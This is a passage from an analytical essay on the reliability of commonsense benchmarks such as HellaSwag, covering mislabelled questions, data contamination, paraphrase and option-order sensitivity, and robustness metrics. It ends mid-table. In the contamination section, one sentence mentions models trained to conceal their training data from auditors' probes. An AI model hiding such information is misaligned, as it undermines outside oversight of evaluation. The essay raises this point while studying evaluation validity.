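Two equally good endings limit what even a perfect model can score. Suppose a share $q$ of questions have two equally good endings, one of them official, and another share $w$ have a wrong official answer. A model that always recognises the best endings and picks at random when there are two will score

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - w$$

With Gemini's figures of 8.0% and 1.1%, this comes to 94.9%, close to the human score of 95.6%. With Claude's figures, it comes to about 86%, which several models exceed. Either Claude labelled too many questions as ties, or models can often pick the ending marked correct even when both are good, perhaps because one is a real sentence and the other is machine-written.

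Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, studied the same problem with human judges. They took 125 questions from each of SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA and collected five ratings of every answer, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), from people who couldn't see the other options. In one question, Ash has retaken a failed test and redeemed themselves, and the model must say how Ash will feel. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer.

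The highest-rated answer differed from the official one in 22.4% of questions in both datasets. These official answers aren't all necessarily wrong, since when people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the official answer in over 87% of cases. The two methods can disagree because five ratings is a small sample and an answer that seems fine alone may look worse beside a better one. But when the researchers read the problematic questions, they found most were ambiguous or had an answer that didn't fit the question, while most of the others had no prominent issue.

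| | Problematic questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA, average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% |
| SocialIQA, people | 71.2% | 94.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, average of nine models | 63.4% | 82.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, people | 70.4% | 92.6% |

Both people and models do much worse on the problematic questions. Palta and colleagues report that the models' accuracy fell further than people's, which is true of SocialIQA but not of CommonsenseQA, where the average model lost 19 points and people lost 22. With only 28 problematic questions per dataset, the difference between models and people is not reliable on either one.

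On SocialIQA, problematic questions are less than a quarter of the sample but account for nearly half of the average model's errors. A filter that keeps the questions models get wrong would therefore raise the share of problematic ones, as AFLite may have done with the inference datasets. Palta and colleagues did not study HellaSwag, where the problem may be smaller because its builders replaced many of the distractors that people found convincing.

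### GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues made GoldenSwag, released with the first version of their paper, by deleting HellaSwag questions with:

- a nonsensical or ungrammatical context or correct ending, or language errors in a distractor
- an official answer that Claude disputed, another ending that it considered equally good, or no plausible ending at all
- content that Claude refused to process on ethical grounds
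- endings of very uneven length (a gap above 30%, or above 15% if the longest ending was correct)
- endings from which at least seven of ten models could pick the right one without the context

This left 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original set. The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while the smaller ones scored lower. Without the context, the smaller models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

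The rise for large models makes sense if faulty questions had been lowering their scores. The fall for small models may be due to the filter rather than weak robustness, because it removed questions where the longest ending happened to be correct, along with most of those that could be answered from the endings alone. The filtering also partly explains the below-chance scores without the context, because the team deleted questions that these same models had answered correctly in that test.

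Another weakness of GoldenSwag is that its rules remove questions with a nonsensical context or correct ending, but not those with nonsensical distractors, which Claude had found in 84.5% of questions. This may be why the *BenchMarker* audit found no fewer shortcuts in GoldenSwag than in HellaSwag.

The 2026 version of the paper gives a less optimistic view of cleaning, emphasising that strict filtering would remove most of the video-caption questions. In its annotation, Claude likewise rated only 2.0% of these as high quality, compared with 6.3% of the WikiHow questions. The remaining questions would mostly test knowledge of how-to advice. This shift in subject matter could change a model's score, even if every deletion was justified.

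### Memorised questions

A model can also answer a sound question correctly because it has seen it before. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or their source text in a model's training data, raises original accuracy without making the model any better at questions it hasn't seen. HellaSwag's builders withheld the answers to its test questions, but most people now evaluate models on its public validation set. The correct endings to its WikiHow questions are also real sentences from a public website, so a model trained on the article may assign the correct ending a higher probability only because it has memorised it.

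Google's first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), describes how sensitive HellaSwag scores are to training data. Google trained its models for a hundred extra steps on web extracts that matched HellaSwag's training questions and had been kept out of the original training data. Accuracy on the validation questions was then 89.6% for Gemini Pro and 96.0% for Gemini Ultra, compared with official results of 84.7% and 87.8% without the extra training. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the models saw one solved example in the tests after extra training and ten in the official tests. Still, a small amount of training on related text may have raised accuracy by several points, even though the extracts did not correspond to the validation questions.

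*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports a larger effect from openly training on HellaSwag's own training questions. Mistral 7B scored 83.2% without such training, 84.7% after training on the correct endings, and 96.3%, slightly above the human score, after training on both correct and wrong ones. Most of the gain came with the wrong endings, which could have taught the model either to apply its common sense more precisely or to recognise the benchmark's machine-written distractors.

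### How contaminated HellaSwag is

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of models, names HellaSwag as one of only two tests whose scores seemed to have benefited from contamination. Meta found that 8.4% of HellaSwag's questions were contaminated, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a similar figure of 8.3%. By Meta's measure, the largest Llama 2 model scored about seven points higher on contaminated questions than on the others. If contamination caused that whole gap, it raised the overall score by only about 0.6 points, because so few questions were contaminated.

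Meta's next report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), used a looser test based on shared runs of eight tokens and found both high contamination and a high estimated gain on HellaSwag. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) also reports substantial contamination of HellaSwag in two training corpora, including the Pile, a large public collection of text. But *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a public tracker, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which uses exact matches and shows negligible contamination of HellaSwag in the Pile. The tracker's contamination rate for HellaSwag is at most 0.1% in six web snapshots from 2025.

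These results can all be correct, because short runs of words match much more easily than long passages. Everyday phrases may inflate the looser count. The stricter count may miss real contamination, because HellaSwag adds labels such as "[title]" and "[step]" to its WikiHow contexts, and an exact search could fail to match an article without them.

An experiment is more informative than either count. *DataComp-LM* (2024) deleted matching text from its training data wherever a page contained a HellaSwag question and at least one of its endings, then retrained the model. The score did not fall from its original 77.9%, so copies of the questions weren't inflating the result, at least for that model. The deletion would have missed WikiHow articles whose wording or layout differed from the benchmark's.

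*ConStat* (2024) tests, without examining the training data, whether a model does better on a benchmark than its results on comparable questions would predict, based on how other models do on both. It finds no inflation of HellaSwag scores for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, but estimates inflation of roughly 7 to 11 points for some other models. If most models were trained on the same WikiHow articles, though, this method will miss the advantage they share. It also can't easily separate contamination from weak robustness, because a model that has memorised the original questions and a model that is sensitive to small changes will both do worse on the comparison questions.

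Outsiders usually can't find out whether a model was trained on the test questions by questioning it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that such methods can fail if the developer has trained the model not to reveal its training data.

### Why variants can leak too

Benchmark builders often propose variants as a remedy for memorisation. If a model has memorised the lacrosse question, a version about hockey with new endings should show whether it can still work out what happens next. A large drop in score on such variants may be a sign of memorisation, if the new questions are no harder and no more faulty than the old ones.

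The variants can also end up in training data, and a model that saw an original question in training may benefit even when it is tested on a rewording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use the term soft contamination for training data that contains semantic duplicates, which pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. Developers' usual filters look for matching text, and none of the filters the team tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates it had found.

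The team trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. Exact copies and reworded versions raised accuracy equally. Accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which the team estimated to be their natural frequency. Accuracy did not rise on a related test, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR. However, Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test, which may have been too hard for it.

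Leaked variants could therefore make a model look robust, because it would do well on both the original and the rewording without having a more general ability. Spiesberger and colleagues did not train on duplicates of HellaSwag questions, and the effect varied across the benchmarks they used. The effect might be weaker for everyday situations, which share less of a template than logic puzzles or mystery stories. But HellaSwag's distractors have a common origin, and the Mistral result suggests that a model can learn a great deal from them.

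### Does contamination explain the context-removal results?

Contamination could also explain why models so often give the same answer on HellaSwag with and without the context, since a model can recall a memorised ending without it. Chizhov and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each validation question's embedding was from its nearest neighbours in HellaSwag's training set. If models were relying on near-duplicates seen in training, the questions on which their answers stayed the same should have closer neighbours than the rest. The team found no significant difference, whether or not the models' training data was public.

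This is reasonable evidence against one kind of contamination, but the test uses HellaSwag's training set as a stand-in for the data the models were actually trained on. If a model had seen the validation questions themselves, or the WikiHow articles behind them, the distance to the nearest training question would not reveal it. The test would also miss a model that had learned from the training set how distractors generally differ from real endings, because that knowledge would help equally on questions with and without close neighbours.

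## Rewording a question without changing its answer

If a change to a benchmark question preserves its meaning, the model's answer should stay the same. If $f(x)$ is the ending a model chooses for question $x$ and $T$ is the change, then $f(T(x))$ should be the same ending as $f(x)$, even if its wording or its place in the list is new. Robustness also requires that the ending be correct, because a model can be consistently wrong.

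The SWAG question about the pianist allows five changes of this kind:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased context | "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano" becomes "A woman sits down at the piano on a stage" |
| Paraphrased ending | "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" becomes "anxiously puts her fingers on the keys" |
| Reordered options | the correct ending moves from fourth place to first |
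| Changed prompt format | the endings have the labels A to D instead of 1 to 4 |
| Typing error | "piano" becomes "paino" |

The scoring method determines which of these changes can matter. Log-likelihood scoring gives the model one ending at a time, so the order and labels of the options have no effect. A typing error in the context can affect the scores of all four endings, but an error in one ending directly lowers only that ending's score. Chizhov and colleagues' results on language errors fit this pattern. A more direct test would add typing errors to sound questions and run the same models on the original and altered versions.

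### Why rare wordings score badly

Log-likelihood scores depend on wording, so a correct ending in unusual words can get a low score even when the model can predict what happens next.

This example reuses the kettle question with new invented probabilities. A man has put a kettle on the stove. The correct ending is "awaits the boil", and "leaves the house" is a distractor. The table also gives another wording of each ending.

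| Ending | Probability of each word | Summed score |
|---|---|---|
| awaits the boil (correct, original) | 0.002, 0.3, 0.05 | −10.41 |
| waits for it to boil (correct, reworded) | 0.05, 0.6, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 | −6.39 |
| leaves the house (wrong, original) | 0.01, 0.3, 0.1 | −8.11 |
| goes out (wrong, reworded) | 0.02, 0.04 | −7.13 |

With the original wordings, the model picks the ending in which the man leaves the house. Both original endings have three words, so dividing their scores by length doesn't change this. The model gives a fairly high probability to the man waiting for the water only when that ending is worded in ordinary English.

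### How ParaEval works

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, propose a remedy called ParaEval, which scores each option by its most probable wording. The steps are:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 answers the question in its own words. If the answer is correct, it becomes an extra wording of the correct option.
2. Claude writes five alternative wordings of every option. Its instructions are to keep the meaning but vary the length, vocabulary and word order.
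3. A program deletes duplicates, along with any new wording that also occurs under a different option. Each option now has up to six wordings, including the original.
4. The evaluator computes the summed log-likelihood of every wording, and each option gets the highest score among its wordings.

For an option $a_i$ with wordings $a_i^{(0)}, \dots, a_i^{(k)}$ and a question $q$, the score is

$$\hat{s}_i = \max_{j \in \{0,\dots,k\}} \log P\big(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\big)$$

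In the kettle example, the best scores are −6.39 for waiting and −7.13 for leaving, so the model now gets the question right.

The distractors need new wordings too, because each additional wording gives an ending another chance to get a high score. If a model scored wordings at random, a correct ending with six wordings would beat three distractors with one wording each in 6 out of 9 cases, or 67%. Janeiro and colleagues reworded only the correct ending as a diagnostic. Their English model with one billion parameters rose from 44.5% to 50.2% on HellaSwag and from 33.3% to 62.5% on MMLU. Rewording only the correct ending can never lower a score and would help even a model that scored wordings at random, so these gains do not confirm the paper's conclusion that many apparent errors are only mismatches of phrasing.

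### Testing ParaEval on matched models

To find out whether wording distorts comparisons between models, the team trained English models on a collection of educational web pages and Spanish models on a machine translation of the same pages. Each language had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that neither language's text was split into more pieces than the other's. As a control, the team trained another English model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back. If training gave all these models the same knowledge, they should get about the same score on a fair test.

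The table shows the results on HellaSwag, which the team also translated into Spanish. The last three rows show existing open models, which the team tested without retraining.

| Models compared | Standard scores | Gap | ParaEval scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, 1B | 44.4%, 43.6% | 0.8 | 41.3%, 41.5% | −0.2 |
| English and Spanish, 3B | 49.4%, 48.1% | 1.3 | 46.4%, 46.1% | 0.3 |
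| English and Spanish, 8B | 54.6%, 53.0% | 1.6 | 51.6%, 51.1% | 0.5 |
| English and back-translated English, 1B | 44.5%, 40.1% | 4.4 | 41.5%, 42.7% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B in English and Spanish | 65.4%, 58.5% | 6.9 | 62.6%, 56.6% | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B in English and Spanish | 64.7%, 58.6% | 6.1 | 61.6%, 56.6% | 5.0 |
| Nemotron-3 120B in English and Spanish | 68.0%, 63.3% | 4.7 | 64.7%, 61.4% | 3.4 |

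The back-translation control is the most convincing result, because both models answer the same English questions and differ mainly in the style of their training text. Under standard scoring, that difference in style looks like a 4.4-point difference in ability. Under ParaEval, the gap is smaller and reversed.

The English–Spanish result is weaker than stated. In the detailed results, ParaEval narrows the HellaSwag gap by about one point with Claude's paraphrases but by only 0 to 0.3 points with those from GPT and Gemini, whereas the paper gives a range of 0.3 to 1.2 points whichever model writes the paraphrases. The back-translation gap shrank with all three.

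On the three large models, the gaps between English and Spanish scores were 4.7 to 6.9 points, and ParaEval reduced them by only 0.9 to 1.4 points. The remaining gaps could reflect a real difference in ability, because nobody matched these models' English and Spanish training data. Translation errors in the Spanish questions could also contribute.

The results also depend on using the summed score. On the science test ARC-Easy, ParaEval removed the 1.8-point gap between the smallest English and Spanish models when scores were summed. When scores were normalised by length, it only narrowed the gap from 4.3 to 2.5 points.

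All of the English scores in the table fell by about three points except the back-translated model's, which rose. The others probably fell because paraphrasing repairs bad distractors. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that their English model had benefited on ARC-Easy from badly phrased wrong options, which were easy to dismiss. HellaSwag has many garbled, machine-written distractors, and a model can give a tidier wording of one a higher score than the original. ParaEval therefore removes a wording bias but also makes HellaSwag a somewhat different test.

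### Best, average or worst wording

Janeiro and colleagues use the maximum score across wordings because they want to know whether a model has the knowledge in any form. Averaging the scores would instead test whether the model handles all the wordings. In the kettle example, the averages are −8.40 for waiting and −7.62 for leaving, so the wrong ending again scores higher. The 8B English model scored 54.6% on HellaSwag with the original wordings, 51.6% with the maximum and 48.0% with the average.

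The paper reports that averaging fails to close the gap between languages. This holds for the two ARC tests, where the gaps were between four and six points. On HellaSwag, however, averaging narrowed the gap at every model size, though for the two larger sizes, taking the maximum narrowed it more.

Scoring each option by its best paraphrase can expose fragile answers. In one ARC-Easy question, the correct option was "They slow down" and a distractor was "They speed up". The model scored them −9.9 and −12.5, so it chose correctly. The best paraphrases, "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", scored −8.2 and −8.1, so the model switched to the wrong answer. Its original success had depended on a difference in phrasing. On the whole test, 149 of the English model's answers went from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right. About one answer in ten therefore switched between right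 and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

But taking the maximum can also hide how sensitive a model is to wording. A model gets full credit if one wording of the correct ending beats every wording of the distractors, even if the other five would have lost. This is reasonable for comparing the knowledge of two models trained on different kinds of text, but it is a poor guide to how well a model will do when the wording is fixed.

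Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a factual question's meaning but make other models answer it incorrectly. Among SimpleQuestions items that GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it answered 10% incorrectly when given one paraphrase of each question. When given five, it answered at least one incorrectly for 26% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, the rates were 6% and 15%.

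These rates come from factual questions and deliberately difficult paraphrases, so they don't predict how GPT-5 would do on HellaSwag. They also cover only questions that were first answered correctly, so they leave out any wrong answers that a paraphrase would have corrected. Some of the original correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model could get wrong on a second attempt even with the same wording.

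### Paraphrased contexts

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions and left the options unchanged. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, including 15,011 questions from HellaSwag. They tested 34 models, showing each the four options and taking the most probable option number as its answer.

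On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for roughly 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. Going by the scores the paper lists, average accuracy across all models and benchmarks fell from about 59% on the original wording to 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase. This comparison is approximate because the averages may not cover the same questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that is 1 for an identical order) above 0.9 on every benchmark.

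The drop in accuracy on HellaSwag is hard to interpret because GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way" when paraphrasing. HellaSwag contexts often stop mid-sentence, and the options supply the rest. If the context ends with "She" and the paraphrase turns this into "She begins to play", none of the endings fits grammatically, and the paraphrase already states what happens next. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from broken questions.

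Lunardi and colleagues did not check the paraphrases by hand. They argue that the paraphrases are sound, partly because the number of different answers rises steadily as they add wordings. But adding wordings can never lower this number, even if the paraphrases change the meaning. They also point out that accuracy was the same on the first and last paraphrases, but this would be equally true if both sets had similar faults.

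Consistency alone is weak evidence of ability. Six of the 34 models had identical or nearly identical scores on every benchmark, including 25% on HellaSwag, which suggests that they gave the same option number for every question. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent, but among larger models the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

In a separate experiment, Janeiro and colleagues reworded both the contexts and the endings in HellaSwag by translating them into Spanish and back. Their English models' scores fell by 1.5 points at one billion parameters, 2.4 at three billion and 3.7 at eight billion. All three models were trained on ordinary English text, so the drop could come from either unfamiliar phrasing or translation errors.

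*RoParQ* (2025) paraphrases questions from CommonsenseQA and three other benchmarks, and deliberately keeps those that a model answered correctly in some wordings but not in others. Its questions are therefore more sensitive to rewording than the originals, which makes the dataset less useful for estimating how often rewording matters. It can still be used to compare models or test whether training helps.

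### Option order and prompt format

When a model sees all the options together, their order can greatly affect its score. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on MMLU and repeated some of the experiments on ARC-Challenge. Llama 2 7B scored 41.8% on the original MMLU, 66.4% when the correct answer was always first and 23.4% when it was always last. A preference for the first position can explain both changes without any difference in what the model knows.

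Randomly shuffling the options moved Yi-6B from third place to ninth. But the study shuffled only three MMLU subjects, because options such as "all of the above" had to be rewritten by hand, and chance matters more on such a small set. Across all the study's changes, including unusual option labels and other scoring methods, models moved by up to eight places. Small edits to the instructions, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely affected the ranking.

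Newer models are also sensitive to the order of the answer options. *SCORE* (2025) found that reordering them on MMLU-Pro changed accuracy by 4 to 13.5 points. Llama 3.1 405B led the 70B version by one point in one order and by 12 points in another.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 questions from HellaSwag. It varies the option labels, separators, order, instruction wording and number of solved examples, giving more than 6,500 combinations. The models tested had between one and eight billion parameters. One of them, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag depending on the prompt.

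That range probably reflects the position of the correct ending more than the wording, since one of the option orders always put the correct ending first. A model that nearly always picked the first option would score close to 100% in that order and close to 0% in any order that always put the correct ending elsewhere. The endpoints of the range are also the most extreme results from thousands of prompts. When Habba and colleagues averaged over the other variations, the choice of instruction wording changed Mistral 7B's accuracy by about eight points across the whole dataset. The models' ranking also varied with the prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

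Part of the apparent effect of prompt format can come from how the answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, marking the answers once with fixed matching rules and once with a language model as judge. The rules sometimes missed correct answers written in an unexpected form. Average agreement between rankings of the four open models was 0.31 with the rules and 0.92 with the judge. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so these figures are rough, but the difference is large.

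Other results suggest that a better marking method would not solve the whole problem. *Position* (2025) rewrote each question in eight benchmarks 20 times and tested seven small models. Accuracy on the original wording was up to 15 points above or below accuracy across the rewordings, and some models changed rank. Janeiro and colleagues also cite *Brittlebench* (2026), in which prompt changes that kept the meaning lowered leading models' accuracy by up to 12% and reversed the order of models in most comparisons.

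### When a paraphrase shifts plausibility

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a sentence closely enough for ordinary purposes and still change a completion question. The correct ending only has to be more plausible than the others, so what matters is how far ahead it is. Let $p(e)$ be the plausibility that people assign to an ending $e$, let $y$ be the correct one and let $d$ be the best distractor. The margin is

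$$m = p(y) - p(d)$$

A paraphrase preserves the answer as long as $m$ stays above zero. If the woman "takes a seat near the piano" instead of at it, the ending in which she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll becomes more plausible. A person would probably still choose the ending with her fingers on the keys, but with less confidence. If the two endings had already been almost equally good, this small change could reverse the right answer.

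When a HellaSwag question has two good endings, as in the lacrosse example, a model that changes its answer may only be switching from one good ending to the other, which is not a failure of robustness. Rewording pronoun questions like those in WinoGrande is risky for another reason, because a single word often decides the answer. In the Winograd sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, replacing "too large" with "the wrong size" would leave a natural sentence with no clear answer. Lunardi and colleagues excluded WinoGrande for a different reason, which was that it has only two options per question.

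Paraphrased endings can also change what a question tests. In one ARC-Easy question about identifying a mineral, ParaEval replaced "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" with "Streak test". The ending's score rose from −28.9 to −10.6 and the model's answer became correct. The two phrases refer to the same procedure, but a model could link "streak test" to identifying minerals without being able to describe how the test is done.

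Two people judged 20 English and 20 Spanish paraphrases chosen at random from ParaEval. They accepted 19 of the English ones and all of the Spanish ones. With a sample this small, the true acceptance rate for English could be as low as about 75%. The rejected paraphrase came from a question asking for two terms that describe weather. It replaced "wind direction and amount of erosion" with a longer description that kept the meaning but no longer consisted of two terms.

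Yu and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to reject paraphrases that changed a question's meaning. On TruthfulQA, it accepted 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's paraphrases and 99% of Qwen3-8B's. But Qwen3-8B's paraphrases were much closer to the original wording, which makes them a weak test of robustness. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 96% of its own paraphrases, which were more varied, but this rate may be inflated because the same model wrote and judged them.

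Having people answer the reworded questions is a more direct check on a completion test than asking whether two sentences mean the same thing. If people choose the same endings about as often as before, a drop in a model's score is good evidence of weak robustness. If they also do worse, the rewording has made the question harder or less clear. Neither Lunardi and colleagues nor Janeiro and colleagues report human accuracy on their reworded questions, so some of the drops they measured may be due to harder or less clear wording rather than weak robustness.

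## When a lower score shows weak robustness

A model's knowledge seems fragile when it answers a question correctly but fails on a changed version of it. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) drew this conclusion about all 41 models they tested, writing that current models "lack a true understanding of the commonsense knowledge". They turned 1,600 English and Chinese completion questions into 11,200 variants of seven types, including restated, negated and reordered versions. On the English questions, GPT-4o answered 88.6% of the originals correctly but only 70.2% of the variants, while people scored 95.6% on the originals and 96.0% on the variants.

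Their argument depends on four premises:

1. Each variant tests the same knowledge as its original.
2. The variant is no harder for someone who has that knowledge.
3. The variant is a sound question, with exactly one good answer.
4. The evaluators score originals and variants in an equivalent way.

If all four conditions hold, a drop in accuracy shows that the model can't reliably use what it knows when the question changes. If any of them fails, the drop has at least one other cause.

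### The same knowledge

In one original question, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole. The correct ending is that she "stands and lifts the weight over her head". The sentence-ordering variant presents these events as three numbered sentences in the wrong order and asks for the correct order, with options such as "2-1-3".

A reader who knows nothing about weightlifting can still work out part of the order, because "A lady walks to a barbell" has to come before "She bends down". A model could also know exactly what people do with barbells but fail because of a weakness in matching events to strings of numbers.

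One control is to test the new format on content the model has certainly learned, such as a man who opens a door, walks through it and closes it behind him. If the model can't put those events in order, its trouble is with ordering tasks in general.

Another control is to compare a model's results on each variant with its results on the original question. If both depend on the same knowledge, the model should do much better on variants of questions it got right than on variants of questions it got wrong. A rough version of this check, based on published scores, appears below with the consistency measure.

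### Human scores

Human scores are the best evidence that the variants are no harder than the original questions. Li and colleagues had three crowd workers answer 25 original questions in each language, along with all the variants of those questions. In English, the workers scored half a point higher on the variants. With so few originals, the human score on them has a margin of error of at least five points either way, but GPT-4o scored 18 points lower on the variants and Llama3-70B scored 31 points lower.

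The human average covers all seven types together, so people could have found one type much harder than the others. For example, they could have scored 72% on one type and 100% on the other six and still averaged 96%. This matters little for the negated questions, on which most open models score around 5%, but it could matter for types on which the models' scores drop less.

A more basic problem is that people score close to 100% on both sets, so their scores would not show whether the second set is harder. Adults make almost no mistakes on either 7 + 8 or 17 + 28, but a child who gets 70% of the easier sums right will do worse on the harder ones. To check for a difference in difficulty, a researcher could time adults or test people whose accuracy on the originals is closer to the model's, such as children or people still learning English.

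Human scores are most informative when they do fall, as they did when AFLite filtered SNLI.

### Sound questions

One of the examples Li and colleagues use to illustrate their variants is doubtful. In the scenario-refinement variant of the barbell question, the lady changes her mind, and the sentence to complete begins "Instead of lifting the barbell, she". The official answer is "swings and lands in her arms", but "pulls the barbell forward" is also an option and makes more sense.

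If a share $w$ of the variants is faulty, faults like this can lower a model's score by at most $w$. Human annotators rejected more than half of the 24,260 variants that a language model had generated, and in a check of 100 of the remaining ones, 95 met the paper's guidelines. With a sample of that size, the result is compatible with about 11% of the remaining variants being faulty, which is still well below GPT-4o's 18-point loss. But this was the paper's own check of its dataset, and a stricter reader might have rejected more.

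In *SAGE*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write such variants. They checked 350 of the variants by hand and judged 86.6% sound. They also acknowledged that variants can change a question's difficulty, and that scores on them do not definitively measure whether a model has the underlying knowledge.

### One scoring method

Li and colleagues scored the open models by length-normalised log-likelihood in their main results. They almost certainly used generation scoring for closed models such as GPT-4o, because they specify a sampling temperature of 0.7, which affects only text that a model generates. The human workers saw all the options together, as in generation scoring. Comparing open models with closed ones, or with people, therefore mixes two methods.

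For a single open model, the method is the same for originals and variants, but that method can still affect their scores differently. In the negated barbell question, the context ends with "The lady will not", and the correct option is the least plausible one, "swings and lands in her arms". That option is ungrammatical after "will not", while a wrong option, "adjust her grip and lift the weight", is grammatical. People also tend to write "will not" about things a reader might have expected. For both reasons, a good model of English should give the correct option a low probability.

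Li and colleagues also tested the open models with three solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and generation scoring. The table compares the two setups for two open models on the English variants.

| Variant type | Qwen2.5-72B, log-likelihood | Llama3-70B, log-likelihood | Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning | Llama3-70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated question | 86% | 86% | 92% | 84% |
| Reason for the action | 67% | 57% | 91% | 92% |
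| Sentence ordering | 71% | 36% | 81% | 88% |
| "None of the above" is correct | 43% | 43% | 59% | 42% |
| Scenario changed | 34% | 34% | 58% | 50% |
| Context guessed from the ending | 30% | 29% | 67% | 57% |
| Negated question | 5% | 4% | 80% | 77% |
| Average | 48% | 41% | 75% | 70% |

Qwen's accuracy on negated questions rises from 5% to 80%, so it can evidently handle negation. We can't attribute the whole rise to the change in scoring method, because the solved examples and the reasoning may also have helped. A better test of the scoring method's effect would be to show the model all the options and read its answer, without examples or reasoning.

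Log-likelihood scoring also hides differences between models. Under this scoring, Qwen2.5-0.5B gets 35% on the changed scenarios, and a model more than a hundred times its size gets 34%. In the reasoning setup, the small model gets 32% and the large one gets 58%.

By contrast, both large models do better on the restated questions, getting 86% right compared with about 72% of the originals. Li and colleagues reworded the context and the correct ending but left the distractors unchanged, expecting this to make the questions harder. The smoother wording probably favored the correct ending, as it did when Janeiro and colleagues reworded only the correct endings. The average over all seven types therefore combines large losses with a substantial gain.

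In the reasoning setup, Llama's average matches the 70% that GPT-4o scored when asked directly, and Qwen's is higher. The different test conditions may therefore explain much of why Li and colleagues concluded that closed models are more robust than open ones.

Generation scoring also has problems. Gemma2-9B improves from 40% to 69% in the reasoning setup, but the larger Gemma2-27B falls from 41% to 23%, which is below chance. The most likely reason is that the larger model often failed to give its answer in the required form.

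### Why the size of the drop misleads

Li and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much accuracy drops. Their robust loss accuracy (RLA) is original accuracy minus average accuracy on the variants, so a lower value is supposed to indicate greater robustness.

A smaller drop in score does not necessarily mean that a model is more robust. On the English questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B drops 11.3 points, from 49.5% on the originals to 38.2% on the variants, while Qwen2.5-72B drops 24.3 points, from 72.0% to 47.8%. The larger model drops more but is more accurate on both sets. Random guessing would show no drop, because it scores about 25% on both.

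If a model answers few of the original items correctly, its score can't fall much on the variants. One could correct for this by measuring how much of a model's accuracy above chance remains on the variants. The small Qwen model keeps about 54% and the large one about 48%, so by this measure they are nearly equally robust.

*SAGE* reports the same pattern on its own variants, where RLA rises with size in every open model family. In the Llama family, it rises from 21.8 points for the smallest model to 35.9 for the largest. The team takes this as a sign that gains in capability don't fully carry over into robustness. That is one interpretation, but the largest Llama model also scored nearly four points higher on the variants than the smallest.

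### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem in image recognition. In its example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a changed one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the changed test but also has the larger drop, so neither the changed-test score nor the drop separates robustness from general accuracy.

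Their solution is to ask how well a model does on the changed test compared with ordinary models of the same original accuracy. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the changed one. The baseline $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the changed test that one would expect from a model with accuracy $x$ on the standard test. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

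$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Taori and colleagues estimated the baseline by fitting a line to the scores of 78 image models that had no special robustness training. The line fitted almost perfectly on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test. All 78 models were less accurate on the new photographs, but models that scored higher on the old photographs reliably scored higher on the new ones. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not lift models above the line. Some models trained on far more data were one or two points above it.

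The same calculation is possible for HellaSwag-Pro, although Li and colleagues did not do it. Fitting a straight line to the English scores of the 18 open models from families other than Qwen gives

$$\beta(x) = 29.2 + 0.165x$$

with all values in percent. (Taori and colleagues fitted their line on a transformed scale, which makes little difference over the narrow range here.) The typical model is about half a point away from the line. The last two columns of the table are calculated from this fit.

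| Model | Original accuracy | Variant accuracy | RLA | Expected variant accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 55.4% | 38.5% | 16.9 | 38.3% | +0.1 |
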